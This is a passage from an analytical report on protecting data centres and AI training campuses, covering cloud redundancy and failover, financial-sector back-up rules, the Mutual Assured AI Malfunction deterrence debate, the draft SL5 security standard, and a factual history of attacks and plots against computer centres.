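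Official work has so far concentrated on the computers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) found that the common standards work in the settings they were written for but were not designed for AI training, which leaves operators without a consistent basis for assurance. Guo and Tomlinson's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft published in July 2026 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers the computing environment and leaves the perimeter and the building to a related initiative. SIA has also yet to publish its detailed best practices. Both bodies could improve the evidence without exposing a particular site. For example, an auditor could publish the proportion of sites that passed a common test without naming them.

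## The view that spare capacity elsewhere matters more than walls

Many cloud engineers would spend money on machines elsewhere before stronger walls, so that a service can carry on when a building is lost. They assume that any building may fail sooner or later, because a flood, a power fault or a bad software update can stop a data centre as completely as a bomb can. The operators and their critics disagree about a separate question, which is how well a building would withstand an attack.

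### Regions, zones and copies

AWS, the largest cloud provider, has 123 availability zones in 39 regions, according to TechChannel's *Understanding Availability Zones*. AWS (2024) reports in its white paper on fault isolation that every region has at least three zones, up to about 100 kilometres apart, each with its own power and network connections. AWS aims to power the zones from separate substations and updates their software at different times, so that one fault does not stop two of them.

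Regions are even more separate. AWS considered running its storage service as a single worldwide system, in which customers could access and change their data from anywhere. It kept the regions apart because errors might have spread between them, according to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018). Data stored in one region is therefore not copied to another unless the customer arranges it.

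A second site can take over only if it has the data as well as the computers. With synchronous copying, the system sends each change to both sites and waits for the second to confirm it before treating the change as complete. The second site therefore has every completed change if the first burns down. The wait limits how far apart the sites can be. Light in optical fibre takes about five microseconds per kilometre, so a round trip takes one millisecond between sites 100 kilometres apart and 20 milliseconds at 2,000 kilometres. A transaction that makes 50 such changes one after another would spend a twentieth of a second waiting at 100 kilometres and a full second at 2,000. Over long distances engineers usually copy asynchronously, so the first site carries on without waiting and the distant copy runs slightly behind. Both methods also copy mistakes, such as an accidental deletion, so careful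 operators keep periodic backups too.

*Static stability using Availability Zones*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, describes two kinds of failover. Where any machine can answer any request, machines in all the zones work all the time, and a load balancer stops sending requests to those that fail a health check. A database usually has one primary machine that accepts all changes and a standby in another zone with a copy of the data. If the primary fails, the standby takes over and the system redirects traffic to it.

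In both cases the replacement machines are already running. AWS engineers distrust plans to start new machines after a failure, because the software that starts machines is more complex than the software that keeps them running, and so is more likely to fail in the same emergency.

Two targets determine how much spare capacity a service needs elsewhere. The recovery point objective is how much recent data may be lost, measured in time. The recovery time objective is how long the service may take to start working again. A museum that backs up its website every night and can manage without it for two days has a recovery point of 24 hours and a recovery time of 48. A payment system may need a recovery point near zero and a recovery time of minutes, which requires synchronous copies and a running standby. Owners who keep no copy elsewhere may never recover their data, as happened to some after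 the data-centre fires in Strasbourg in 2021 and Daejeon, South Korea, in 2025.

### How far three zones go

Suppose a service runs in three zones, each able to handle 100 requests a second, and receives 200 requests a second at its busiest. Each zone then runs at two thirds of its capacity. If one zone fails, the other two handle 100 requests each and every customer still gets an answer. If two fail, the last zone can handle half the requests, provided the operator turns the rest away. Otherwise that zone may slow to a halt and serve nobody. AWS uses the same proportions for its own three-zone services. It runs them at 66% of the load it has tested, so it has 50% more capacity than the traffic requires.

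Suppose that each of the three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and that the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely. The chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. This calculation excludes common-cause failures. If a war or a faulty update disables all three zones at once every 1,000 years on average, the yearly risk of losing everything rises about a thousandfold, to slightly over one in 1,000.

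A fourth zone in the same region would reduce the risk from independent failures to one in 100 million, but it would barely change the total risk if the shared event disabled that zone too. Halving each zone's own 1% risk with better fences would also barely change the total. A copy in a distant region would help much more, as long as the same event could not disable it. Distant regions can still share some dependencies, and AWS acknowledges that a few operations rely on a single region.

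It is harder to assume that sites will fail independently when the threat is deliberate attack, because someone who has disabled one site may go on to the next. AWS designs its zones so that a power or water failure, earthquake, fire, tornado or flood should not affect two at once, but its examples do not include deliberate attack. A hundred kilometres between sites gives little protection against drones or missiles. Cloud customers faced this danger in March 2026, when drones hit AWS data centres in the Gulf.

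### What US regulators concluded after September 2001

Financial regulators adopted much the same reasoning before the public cloud existed. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Congressional Research Service advised that businesses and agencies now had to consider the complete loss of a building. It said they needed copies of their applications as well as their data files, because re-creating the applications could take a long time. They also needed to test their back-up sites regularly.

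In April 2003 three US financial agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the *Interagency Paper on Sound Practices* in the Federal Register. It covers clearing and settlement, the work of completing payments and trades that the parties have already agreed. If a large institution cannot pay what it owes by the end of the day, others that were counting on the money may be unable to pay either. The agencies were particularly concerned about firms whose main site, back-up site and staff were all in one region.

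The agencies said a back-up site should be far enough away to escape the dangers facing the main site. It should not use the same power, water, transport or telecommunications, and should still work if nobody from the main site could get there. The agencies wanted the organisations at the centre of the markets to recover within the business day, with a goal of two hours. Firms that handled at least 5% of a critical market were to aim for four hours. These times were goals to plan and test against, and the agencies accepted that recovery in a real emergency might take longer. They did not ask anyone to move a main data centre out of the city.

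About 90 organisations and individuals had commented on the draft, and many of their objections still apply to cloud services. Many firms said they could recover by the end of the day only with synchronous copying, which would require the back-up site to be fairly close. Some warned that high costs could drive firms out of certain markets and concentrate the business in fewer firms. Others pointed out that the back-up sites outside New York were clustered in a few places, so a targeted attack on one of them could disable many firms' back-ups at once. The final version of the interagency paper set no minimum distance, but it called for the central organisations to have plans substantially in place by the end of 2004, with back-up sites well beyond the range of synchronous copying.

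The companies that clear most American securities trades use such an arrangement. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) describes one data centre in each of two regions, each with a companion site that holds a synchronous copy. In June 2025 the SEC did not object to their moving core systems to a public cloud with two regions of three zones each, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Greenlights Cloud Shift for Major Clearing Corporations*. Six zones give more protection against losing a building, but one company runs all six, so a fault in its software or management could make them fail together.

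### The price of a second site

Spare capacity costs much more than security. In the earlier example of an imaginary 100-megawatt site, the building cost $1.17 billion, of which 5%, or $58.5 million, went to security. Spreading the same service across three zones so that it could survive the loss of any one would require 150 megawatts. The extra 50 megawatts would cost $585 million, excluding computers, which is ten times the security budget. The owner would need 100% extra capacity with two zones, because each would have to be able to carry the whole load, but only a third extra with four.

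The comparison somewhat overstates the case for fences, because spare capacity also covers breakdowns, accidental fires and maintenance. An owner who needs it for those reasons gets the protection against attack at little extra cost.

Cloud customers have to decide how much of this protection to buy. AWS makes customers who rent its virtual machines responsible for spreading them over several locations. An online shop that keeps everything in one zone to save money will go offline if that zone fails, however many others AWS has. The provider's total spare capacity is therefore a poor guide to how many of its customers would stay online.

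Even customers who can afford to copy their data to a safer place may not be allowed to, because data-sovereignty rules can require them to keep certain data within a country's borders. Simonovich and Beato, in *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure*, warn that such rules and network delays can make it impractical or uneconomical to spread a service geographically. AWS's *Resilience in Amazon Virtual Private Cloud* presents choosing a region as a way to keep data within the boundaries that regulations set. AWS also separates its Chinese regions and its US government regions from the rest, and its services for copying between regions do not work across those divisions.

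Suppose a hospital must keep its records in a country where its cloud provider has only one region. All the copies it may lawfully keep with that provider could be within about 100 kilometres of one another. The hospital could pay for a second provider or its own data centre at the far end of the country, but in a small country that site might be within range of the same missiles.

### Why AI training is harder to move

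The argument for spare capacity is weakest for training large AI models, because the chips usually have to work in step for weeks or months. Once a model is trained, a company can run it at several sites, much like any other cloud service, if each site has a copy and enough suitable chips.

Engineers already expect small failures during training. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on the software that passes data between chips, cites an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 chips, the first network link would probably fail within half an hour, even if links lasted five years on average. One failed part can halt the whole job, so engineers save the model's state at intervals, in a file called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one. If they keep a copy at another site, the loss of a campus destroys only the progress since the last copy.

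A checkpoint doesn't replace the chips, though. Suppose a run needs another 60 days on a campus with 100,000 chips, and the company's next-largest site has 40,000 of the same kind. Finishing the run there would take 150 days, even with no loss of efficiency, and would displace the chips' existing work.

The largest campuses hold a great deal of computing power. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 in Tennessee first by power capacity, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers. By the November update of Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus had overtaken it with about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average electricity demand of San Diego. The order is uncertain because Epoch AI's estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Epoch AI still described Colossus 2 as the largest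 by computing capacity in November.

Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin could reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. A company can divide such a site among many jobs, so losing it might interrupt several projects at once. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) puts North America's share of the power planned in 2025 proposals for giant data centres at 80%, so moving those projects abroad could be difficult.

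Some companies train models across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example, and xAI's Grok 3 as a model trained in one place. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta runs training jobs on 100,000 chips in several buildings. Meta is now preparing to extend these jobs across regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart, because single locations cannot supply enough power.

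Spreading a training run over several sites does not by itself make it safer. In ordinary synchronised training, every site has to finish a step before any can start the next, so losing one site stops them all. A run across four sites therefore has more places where a failure can stop it than a run on one campus.

Google researchers have built a system that can keep training a model when some of its chips fail. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), several groups of chips each train their own copy of the model on different data. A central program periodically merges the changes from whichever groups are available and sends the result back. If one group fails, the others continue. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, a system with eight groups spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that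 could drop failed chips and continue. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that the team used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) across four US regions. In separate tests, training continued after entire groups failed.

These results are encouraging, but the models were small compared with current ones such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which has two trillion parameters. The simulated chips also came back after a delay, as they would after a breakdown but not after a building's destruction. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a less favourable result from an independent experiment across three supercomputers. Sites left the run four times without any loss of training data, but the resulting model was worse at predicting text than one trained at a single site, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 34.7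 against 28.2.

Network connections can be a small part of the cost. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a ten-gigawatt training run across 23 American sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Real networks may cost far more. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel says that Microsoft alone has signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion to connect its data centres. Epoch expects companies to prefer single large campuses while they can get enough power for them, because training across sites complicates the engineering and requires permits in many places.

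A run that survives the loss of a site continues more slowly. If one of four equal sites is destroyed, the run loses a quarter of its computing power until the company can replace it. To make up the loss at once, the company would need idle chips in reserve, like the spare capacity of the three-zone service. Epoch estimated the cost of the Abilene campus at $32 billion, so half as much capacity again would cost about $16 billion, and the idle chips would lose value as newer ones came out. A company that uses every chip it can get has no such reserve, so it depends more than an ordinary cloud provider does on the defences of the campus.

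## The view that no operator can protect a site from a hostile state

A company can hire guards, install vehicle barriers and rent machines in another region, but it cannot shoot down a missile. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda that draws on the views of more than 20 experts, says that AI companies face state threats that no company can deal with alone.

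Many of the risks to data centres were still "notional" when Clancy and Naugle began modelling how states compete over AI in January 2026. Their finished paper, *AI Sovereignty* (2026), cites Iran's drone attacks on data centres as an example of that competition. Hall's *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (2026) describes the attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war.

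This view is more convincing for missiles and drones than for a state's agents. An agent has to get past a guard or get a job at the site, and alarms, escorts and careful vetting can make both difficult. Some people who fully accept the view think that the vulnerability of AI sites could help keep the peace and that states should preserve it, while others want governments to reduce that vulnerability.

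### The argument for leaving AI sites exposed

The idea of attacking data centres to stop dangerous AI dates back to at least 2023, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international ban on developing more advanced AI, with signatories willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter by airstrike". In March 2025 *Superintelligence Strategy* argued that rival states would threaten advanced AI projects even without a treaty. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

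Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state with sole control of it could dominate every other state, and a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. According to the paper, great powers would disable a rival's project rather than wait to find out which would happen, and a government that expected this would not try for a monopoly. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the nuclear powers.

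The threatened responses form an escalation ladder. A state begins with espionage to learn what its rival is building, then moves to covert sabotage and open cyberattacks. Strikes on data centres come next, though the authors say these are probably unnecessary. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, explains that a ladder gives the other side a chance to back down before the attacks get worse.

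The threat of sabotage works only while the sites remain vulnerable, and *Superintelligence Strategy* holds that preventing sabotage is infeasible. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, gives several reasons. The largest data centres are hard to build underground because they are so big and give off so much heat, security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax", and the supply of the best chips is fragile. A company that tried to fix these problems would fall behind competitors that spent the time and money on their models.

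Some of the paper's recommendations would keep AI sites exposed. It proposes building them far from cities, so that an attack would endanger fewer people, and letting rivals see what goes on inside. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise states not to harden AI projects in ways that could look like a drastic escalation. Others in the debate about data-centre security treat a site that an attacker could disable as a problem to fix.

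The argument applies only to projects that might frighten a rival government. It does not apply to a bank's colocation site in a country at war, because leaving that site exposed would not add to stability. The two kinds of site are hard to separate in practice, because one campus can train a new model and serve ordinary customers at the same time.

### Why it differs from nuclear deterrence

A game-theory paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), shows with a simple formula why retaliation restrains nuclear powers. Suppose a first strike costs *I* to carry out. With probability *π* it destroys the enemy's arsenal and wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise the enemy retaliates and inflicts damage *D*. The strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

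*V\* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π*

In an example with invented figures, a strike has a cost of 1 for the attacker, and retaliation does 100 in damage if the strike fails. A strike that is 90% likely to succeed is worthwhile if the prize exceeds about 12. If the enemy has hidden its weapons so well that the chance of success is only 10%, the prize has to exceed 910. When retaliation is nearly certain, almost no prize is large enough to justify a strike.

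According to the paper, no such restraint exists in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human ability in all areas. If the winner keeps control of its system, the loser cannot retaliate, and if the winner loses control, both are ruined. A state that wants to stop its rival therefore has to act before the rival succeeds.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference. They say that MAIM relies on pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the research institute RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the lesson of the Cold War. He says peace lasted because neither side could strike first with impunity, whereas MAIM would keep states permanently ready to strike first.

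### What would trigger an attack

AI progress is gradual and harder to recognise than a nuclear launch. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, published in April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney ask at what point China would draw a red line for the United States. A state could advance in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing.

Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at fully autonomous AI research, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors. Abecassis objects that this is the latest point at which a state could react, and that such research might move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from autonomous research to superintelligence at months or years. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently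 destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be.

Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Governments can monitor both more easily than a model's abilities. But then building a large data centre could itself provoke a threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that this is far from present norms, under which training AI is legitimate business and launching missiles at a data centre is "beyond the pale".

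Even if states agree on a line, each needs to know when its rival has crossed it. Satellites can find a large campus but cannot show what its chips are computing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two possible errors. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to superintelligence, and start sabotage without cause. Or it might miss a real advance that came from better algorithms rather than more chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in this way in January 2025, with a capable model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American counterparts.

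Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish what it can detect only through the inspections that the threat is meant to secure. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a misreading is more dangerous if both sides have prepared to act on it.

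### Whether sabotage would work

Abecassis thinks sabotage could delay a well-funded project but probably not stop it. Developers track training closely and can return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis describes, teams playing the United States and China often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

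Whether a delay matters depends on how far ahead the project is. In the earlier example of a lost campus, moving the training run to a smaller site delayed it by 90 days. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025. A 90-day delay would halve that lead, but the project would still finish first. Wildeford and Delaney add that a company could rebuild destroyed sites or spread its work over many. They also say China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to, which would close the gap without a physical attack.

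Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind a single leading project that depends on vast data centres. For now, the concentration of chips on a few very large campuses supports their argument, but it would support it less if companies learned to train leading models across distant regions.

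Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM could be useful even if it stopped no one. A state that pressed on would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This claim is much weaker than the original one, that no power would dare to try.

### The danger of escalation

A state that threatens sabotage can itself be deterred. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack. Arnold describes how fear could lead each government to suspect that the other is about to attack and to conclude that it had better go first. In an earlier reply, Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned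 of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left, and the situation would be "dangerously unstable". By securing their sites well, owners could therefore remove a hostile state's milder options and leave only the worst.

The stable range of security may be narrow. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, also from MIRI, say that security would have to be strong enough to keep advanced AI from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. Locks, alarms and staff vetting obstruct both kinds of intruder, so an owner could hardly keep out one without hindering the other. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under mutual sabotage as high. They prefer an international agreement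 to halt the most advanced AI work, so they have reason to stress the faults of the alternatives, but Mazarr, who does not propose a halt, reaches a similar judgement.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments come to understand what superintelligence could do. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. They see a choice between organised threats and an unplanned scramble. The replies show that there are other options, though all are untested.

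### What governments could do

Since the attacks in the Gulf, more people, including Emily Harding of CSIS in a March 2026 commentary, have called on states to defend data centres or deter attacks on them. Deterrence theorists distinguish between denial, which persuades an attacker that the attack would fail, and punishment, which persuades the attacker that the consequences would outweigh the gains even if the attack succeeded. An operator can contribute to denial, but only a state can credibly threaten to punish another state.

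Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative to MAIM in which the United States would harden its AI projects, hide their progress and commit in advance to massive retaliation for an attack on them. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without firm agreements. Sites could also be built underground, though Hendrycks and Khoja consider this impractical for the largest campuses.

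Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI programmes. Because such promises would be hard to trust, Mazarr also wants governments to make attacks less rewarding by concealing, dispersing and hardening AI sites, defending them actively and adding spare capacity. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and over many steps, so no single step would seem worth a war. If it came suddenly, the promises would be much harder to keep.

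In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, another RAND proposal, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) likewise favour a more resilient AI industry, and they also want the United States to prepare to counter AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster during the race to AGI, however it turns out, and do not propose to slow it.

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets as the most important of all the measures they considered. The strategy was not among their ten most cost-effective measures, a ranking that also accounted for the effort required and how much others were already doing.

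The large cloud companies have so many data centres that no government is likely to place air defences around them all. A government that defended only a few would reveal which ones it valued most. By Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning, a rival might also take heavy protection for an AI campus as a sign that its owner was bidding for dominance. Neither Mazarr nor Wildeford and Delaney estimate what it would cost to bury or defend a single site.

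### SL5, a standard for resisting states

Some companies and security specialists are trying to find out how much an operator could do to protect a site from a state, apart from stopping missiles. In 2024 RAND proposed a scale of security levels for AI systems. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to thwart the most capable states. A non-profit task force has since turned the idea into a draft standard. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force's participants include AI companies, chip makers, data-centre operators and national-security officials.

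Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, start by defining the attacker, which none of the common data-centre standards do. They plan for an operation comparable to one by 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and the support of a state. This definition serves much of the purpose of a design basis threat. The draft, version 0.1, concentrates on buildings, hardware and other things that take years to prepare, because the task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

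The draft adapts its rules for buildings from those that American intelligence agencies use for rooms where staff handle highly classified information. Machines that hold the protected models stand in "Red Zones", which have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings and usually no windows. Shielding keeps radio signals from leaking out. People enter through pairs of interlocking doors that stop a stranger from following a member of staff inside. At least two authorised people must be present at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance needs an escort. The computer network has no connection to the outside world.

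The rules also require a response to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is out in the open, or within 15 minutes if staff have locked it in approved containers. Either limit is enough only if the barriers hold for longer than that after the first alarm.

SL5 is meant mainly to prevent theft. The draft includes keeping systems available among its goals, but it applies only some of the intelligence agencies' building rules, depending on which threats the company chooses to plan for. A company might plan only for the theft of cryptographic keys and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), in which case sabotage is not covered, or it might add sabotage, the theft of research and an AI system acting on its own. The draft's list of attacks includes insiders and physical intrusion but not missiles or drones.

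Protection against theft can also conflict with protection against destruction. The most sensitive machines working together on a model must be in one building, and transfers to other sites above a set limit must use encrypted disks or similar media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may rule out training across several sites, one way to survive the loss of a campus. Couriers could still carry a copy of the model to a second site.

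Under the draft, a company's security chief would certify the site, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives real assurance compared with government approval. They have not settled how far to separate the power, cooling and fire systems of different Red Zones to limit common-cause failures. They also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without the state's help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* goes further and proposes a national programme to reach the standard, covering sabotage as well as theft.

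If SL5 worked, it would hinder agents and hackers but leave the buildings vulnerable to missiles, which is the combination *Against racing to AGI* warns about. Mazarr would also disperse and defend the sites, so that a missile strike would achieve little.

### The questions that divide the four views

The operators' case depends mostly on how often attacks happen, because their present fences and guards are proportionate only if serious attempts remain rare. A long quiet period in peacetime would support their case, but it would be weak evidence of the risk in a country at war. The critics need evidence of how much harm an attack could do. If one attacker with simple means could cause only local damage, the rising value of a campus would justify less extra protection than they suggest.

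The claim that data centres are badly guarded also needs a standard of comparison. Banks, nuclear plants, substations and telephone exchanges face some of the same attackers, and their owners have had longer to decide how much protection is worth paying for. A data centre that is less protected than a nuclear plant may still be well protected compared with a bank.

Cloud engineers can give physical protection a lower priority only if other sites can take over when one is lost, which war puts in doubt. Advocates of state action, meanwhile, have yet to agree who should pay for defences that no company could buy alone, because the owner, its customers and the public would all benefit.

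## How often are data centres attacked in peacetime, and by whom?

Publicly known attacks on data centres in peacetime are rare. Many of the cases listed as such attacks are other events, such as plots that the police stopped, online threats, or fires at other kinds of site.

Counting threats, foiled plots, vandalism or protests as attacks distorts any estimate of risk. Threats are easy to make, so they can multiply without any rise in attacks. A foiled plot is evidence that somebody wanted to attack, but it doesn't test the site's fences and guards. Vandals damage property without trying to stop a service, and most protesters are exercising a legal right. The count below includes only attempts to destroy or disable the site itself, so it excludes robberies.

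### Computer centres as political targets

The first political attacks on computers took place when few organisations had more than one. In January 1969, students in Montreal occupied the computer centre of Sir George Williams University to protest against its handling of racism complaints against a lecturer. The occupation ended on 11 February with a fire and wrecked machines, at a cost of about two million Canadian dollars. Police arrested 97 people, and Roosevelt Douglas, one of the leaders, received a two-year prison sentence. People still dispute who started the fire.

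On 24 August 1970 four opponents of the Vietnam War bombed Sterling Hall at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which housed the US Army's Mathematics Research Center. The bomb killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who had no part in the Army's work. Karleton Armstrong received a 23-year sentence and served about seven years. Two others received seven-year sentences, and the FBI never found the fourth man. Because the target was a mathematics institute, the bombing only loosely counts as an attack on a data centre.

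Armed left-wing groups in Italy, including the Red Brigades, attacked computer centres in the second half of the 1970s. They saw computers as tools that the state and multinational companies used for control. Italian courts convicted many members of these groups in large trials that also covered murders and kidnappings, so it is hard to match a sentence to an attack on a particular computer centre.

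CLODO, roughly the "committee for liquidating or subverting computers", was a French group around Toulouse that described computers as tools of surveillance and repression. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026), an article on AI and political violence, dates CLODO's bombings to 1980–1983. No court ever convicted a member.

These attackers had little in common beyond their choice of target. Fassnacht's death shows that an attack aimed at property can also kill people. There were far fewer computer centres then, so a handful of attacks was a much higher rate per site than it would be now.

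### From Telehouse to Kathmandu

The reinsurer Pool Re lists five earlier cases in its assessment of the terrorist threat to British data centres, two of which concern the American power grid. In the oldest case, which newspapers reported in 2007, a cell affiliated with al-Qaeda allegedly planned to attack Telehouse Europe, a data centre in London. Pool Re says the exact nature of the plot remains unclear, and it mentions no conviction.

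Seth Pendley's plot to bomb an AWS data centre in Virginia is much better documented. He hoped to "kill off about 70% of the Internet", which nobody could do by destroying one building. The FBI arrested him in April 2021 after he tried to obtain a bomb from an undercover officer, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison that October.

In February 2025, prosecutors in Memphis charged a 25-year-old man with an act of terrorism for allegedly threatening to burn down a data centre belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Pool Re describes the motive as unclear.

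Pool Re says the five cases show that terrorists have had both the intent and the capability to attack data centres and related infrastructure. The cases are better evidence of intent than of capability, because none of the three that concern data centres got as far as an attack. The only completed attack among the five was the 2013 shooting at a Californian substation.

Pool Re's list omits the clearest recent attack on a working data centre. According to The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organisation, demonstrators in Nepal set fire to a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access nationwide. The Soufan Center links the protests to corruption, inequality and unemployment, and notes that the site was not an AI data centre. The attack came from a crowd during mass unrest, so a search limited to terrorist plots would miss it. During such unrest, a site that depends on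 the town police may wait a long time for help.

Other cases must be missing too. *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* (2025), by the risk-intelligence company RANE, reports that up to September 2025 there had been "only sporadic violent plots and a few low-level attacks" on AI infrastructure such as data centres.

### Arson for hire

States also sabotage targets in countries they are not at war with, often through people they have hired. On 23 September 2026, arsonists set fire to a ground station for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, about 40 kilometres south of Warsaw. Starlink's ground stations link its satellites to networks on land. The minister who oversees Poland's intelligence services said he had "no doubt" that Russian intelligence was responsible, according to ABC News' *Poland blames Starlink sabotage on Russia* (2026), an Associated Press report. Officials gave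 few other details at the time.

German police arrested two Turkish men, and by 13 October four people were in detention, according to Reuters' *Germany detains fourth person over Starlink fire in Poland, RMF FM reports* (2026). Turkish police then made 85 arrests, according to the title of DCD's *Turkish police make 85 arrests over last month's arson attack* (2026), though an arrest does not establish guilt.

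The fire was at a satellite ground station, so it does not count as an attack on a data centre. It is still relevant to who might attack one, because a state that pays for arson at one kind of communications site could pay for it at another. The Associated Press has tracked more than 210 incidents across Europe since February 2022 that Western officials link to Russia, or nearly four a month. These incidents involved many kinds of target, so we cannot work out a rate for data centres from the total.

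Motives are hard to establish when attackers are hired. The Polish minister said that Russia recruits disposable agents on platforms such as Telegram, and some of the people who carried out attacks say they did not know who was paying them. A court could therefore convict an arsonist without anyone discovering that a state had ordered the fire.

### Disputes over new data centres

Opposition to data centres has grown quickly in the United States, and most of it is lawful. Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash* describes hundreds of local organisations that object to the water and electricity the sites would use. Opponents often block or delay projects, and Veilleux-Lepage cites a count of $98 billion worth affected between March and June 2025.

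*Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats against local officials and arrests of residents at public meetings during some of these disputes. Threats and arrests should not be added together, because a threat may be a crime, but an arrest at a meeting need not involve violence.

The most serious incident was in Indianapolis, where on 6 April 2026 somebody fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Less than a week earlier, Gibson had supported a data-centre project in his district. SOFX's *FBI, DHS Track 'Anti-Tech Extremism' as AI Backlash Grows* (2026) gives the project's value as $500 million.

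Four days after the shooting, a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. Investigators found writings in which he warned that AI would probably cause human extinction. This grievance differs from disputes over local land and water.

Other incidents from 2026 have a weaker connection to data centres. The US Justice Department named opposition to AI data centres as one motive for a plot against a White House event, which the authorities foiled in June (Combs, 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*). Vandals who damaged an AI laboratory left graffiti calling on people to "Burn the Data Centers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*). In Arizona, a grand jury indicted a man over a June explosion at a substation that supplies a nearby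 data centre (Rossmann, 2026, *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*), but the electrical connection alone does not show that the data centre was the intended target.

The Soufan Center (2026) found that most violent rhetoric about data centres threatens the buildings, although local officials are often targets too. The most serious violence in the United States so far has been at people's homes. Veilleux-Lepage suggests this is because councillors have little or no protection and their addresses are often public. Better protection for sites and executives may shift the threat towards councillors.

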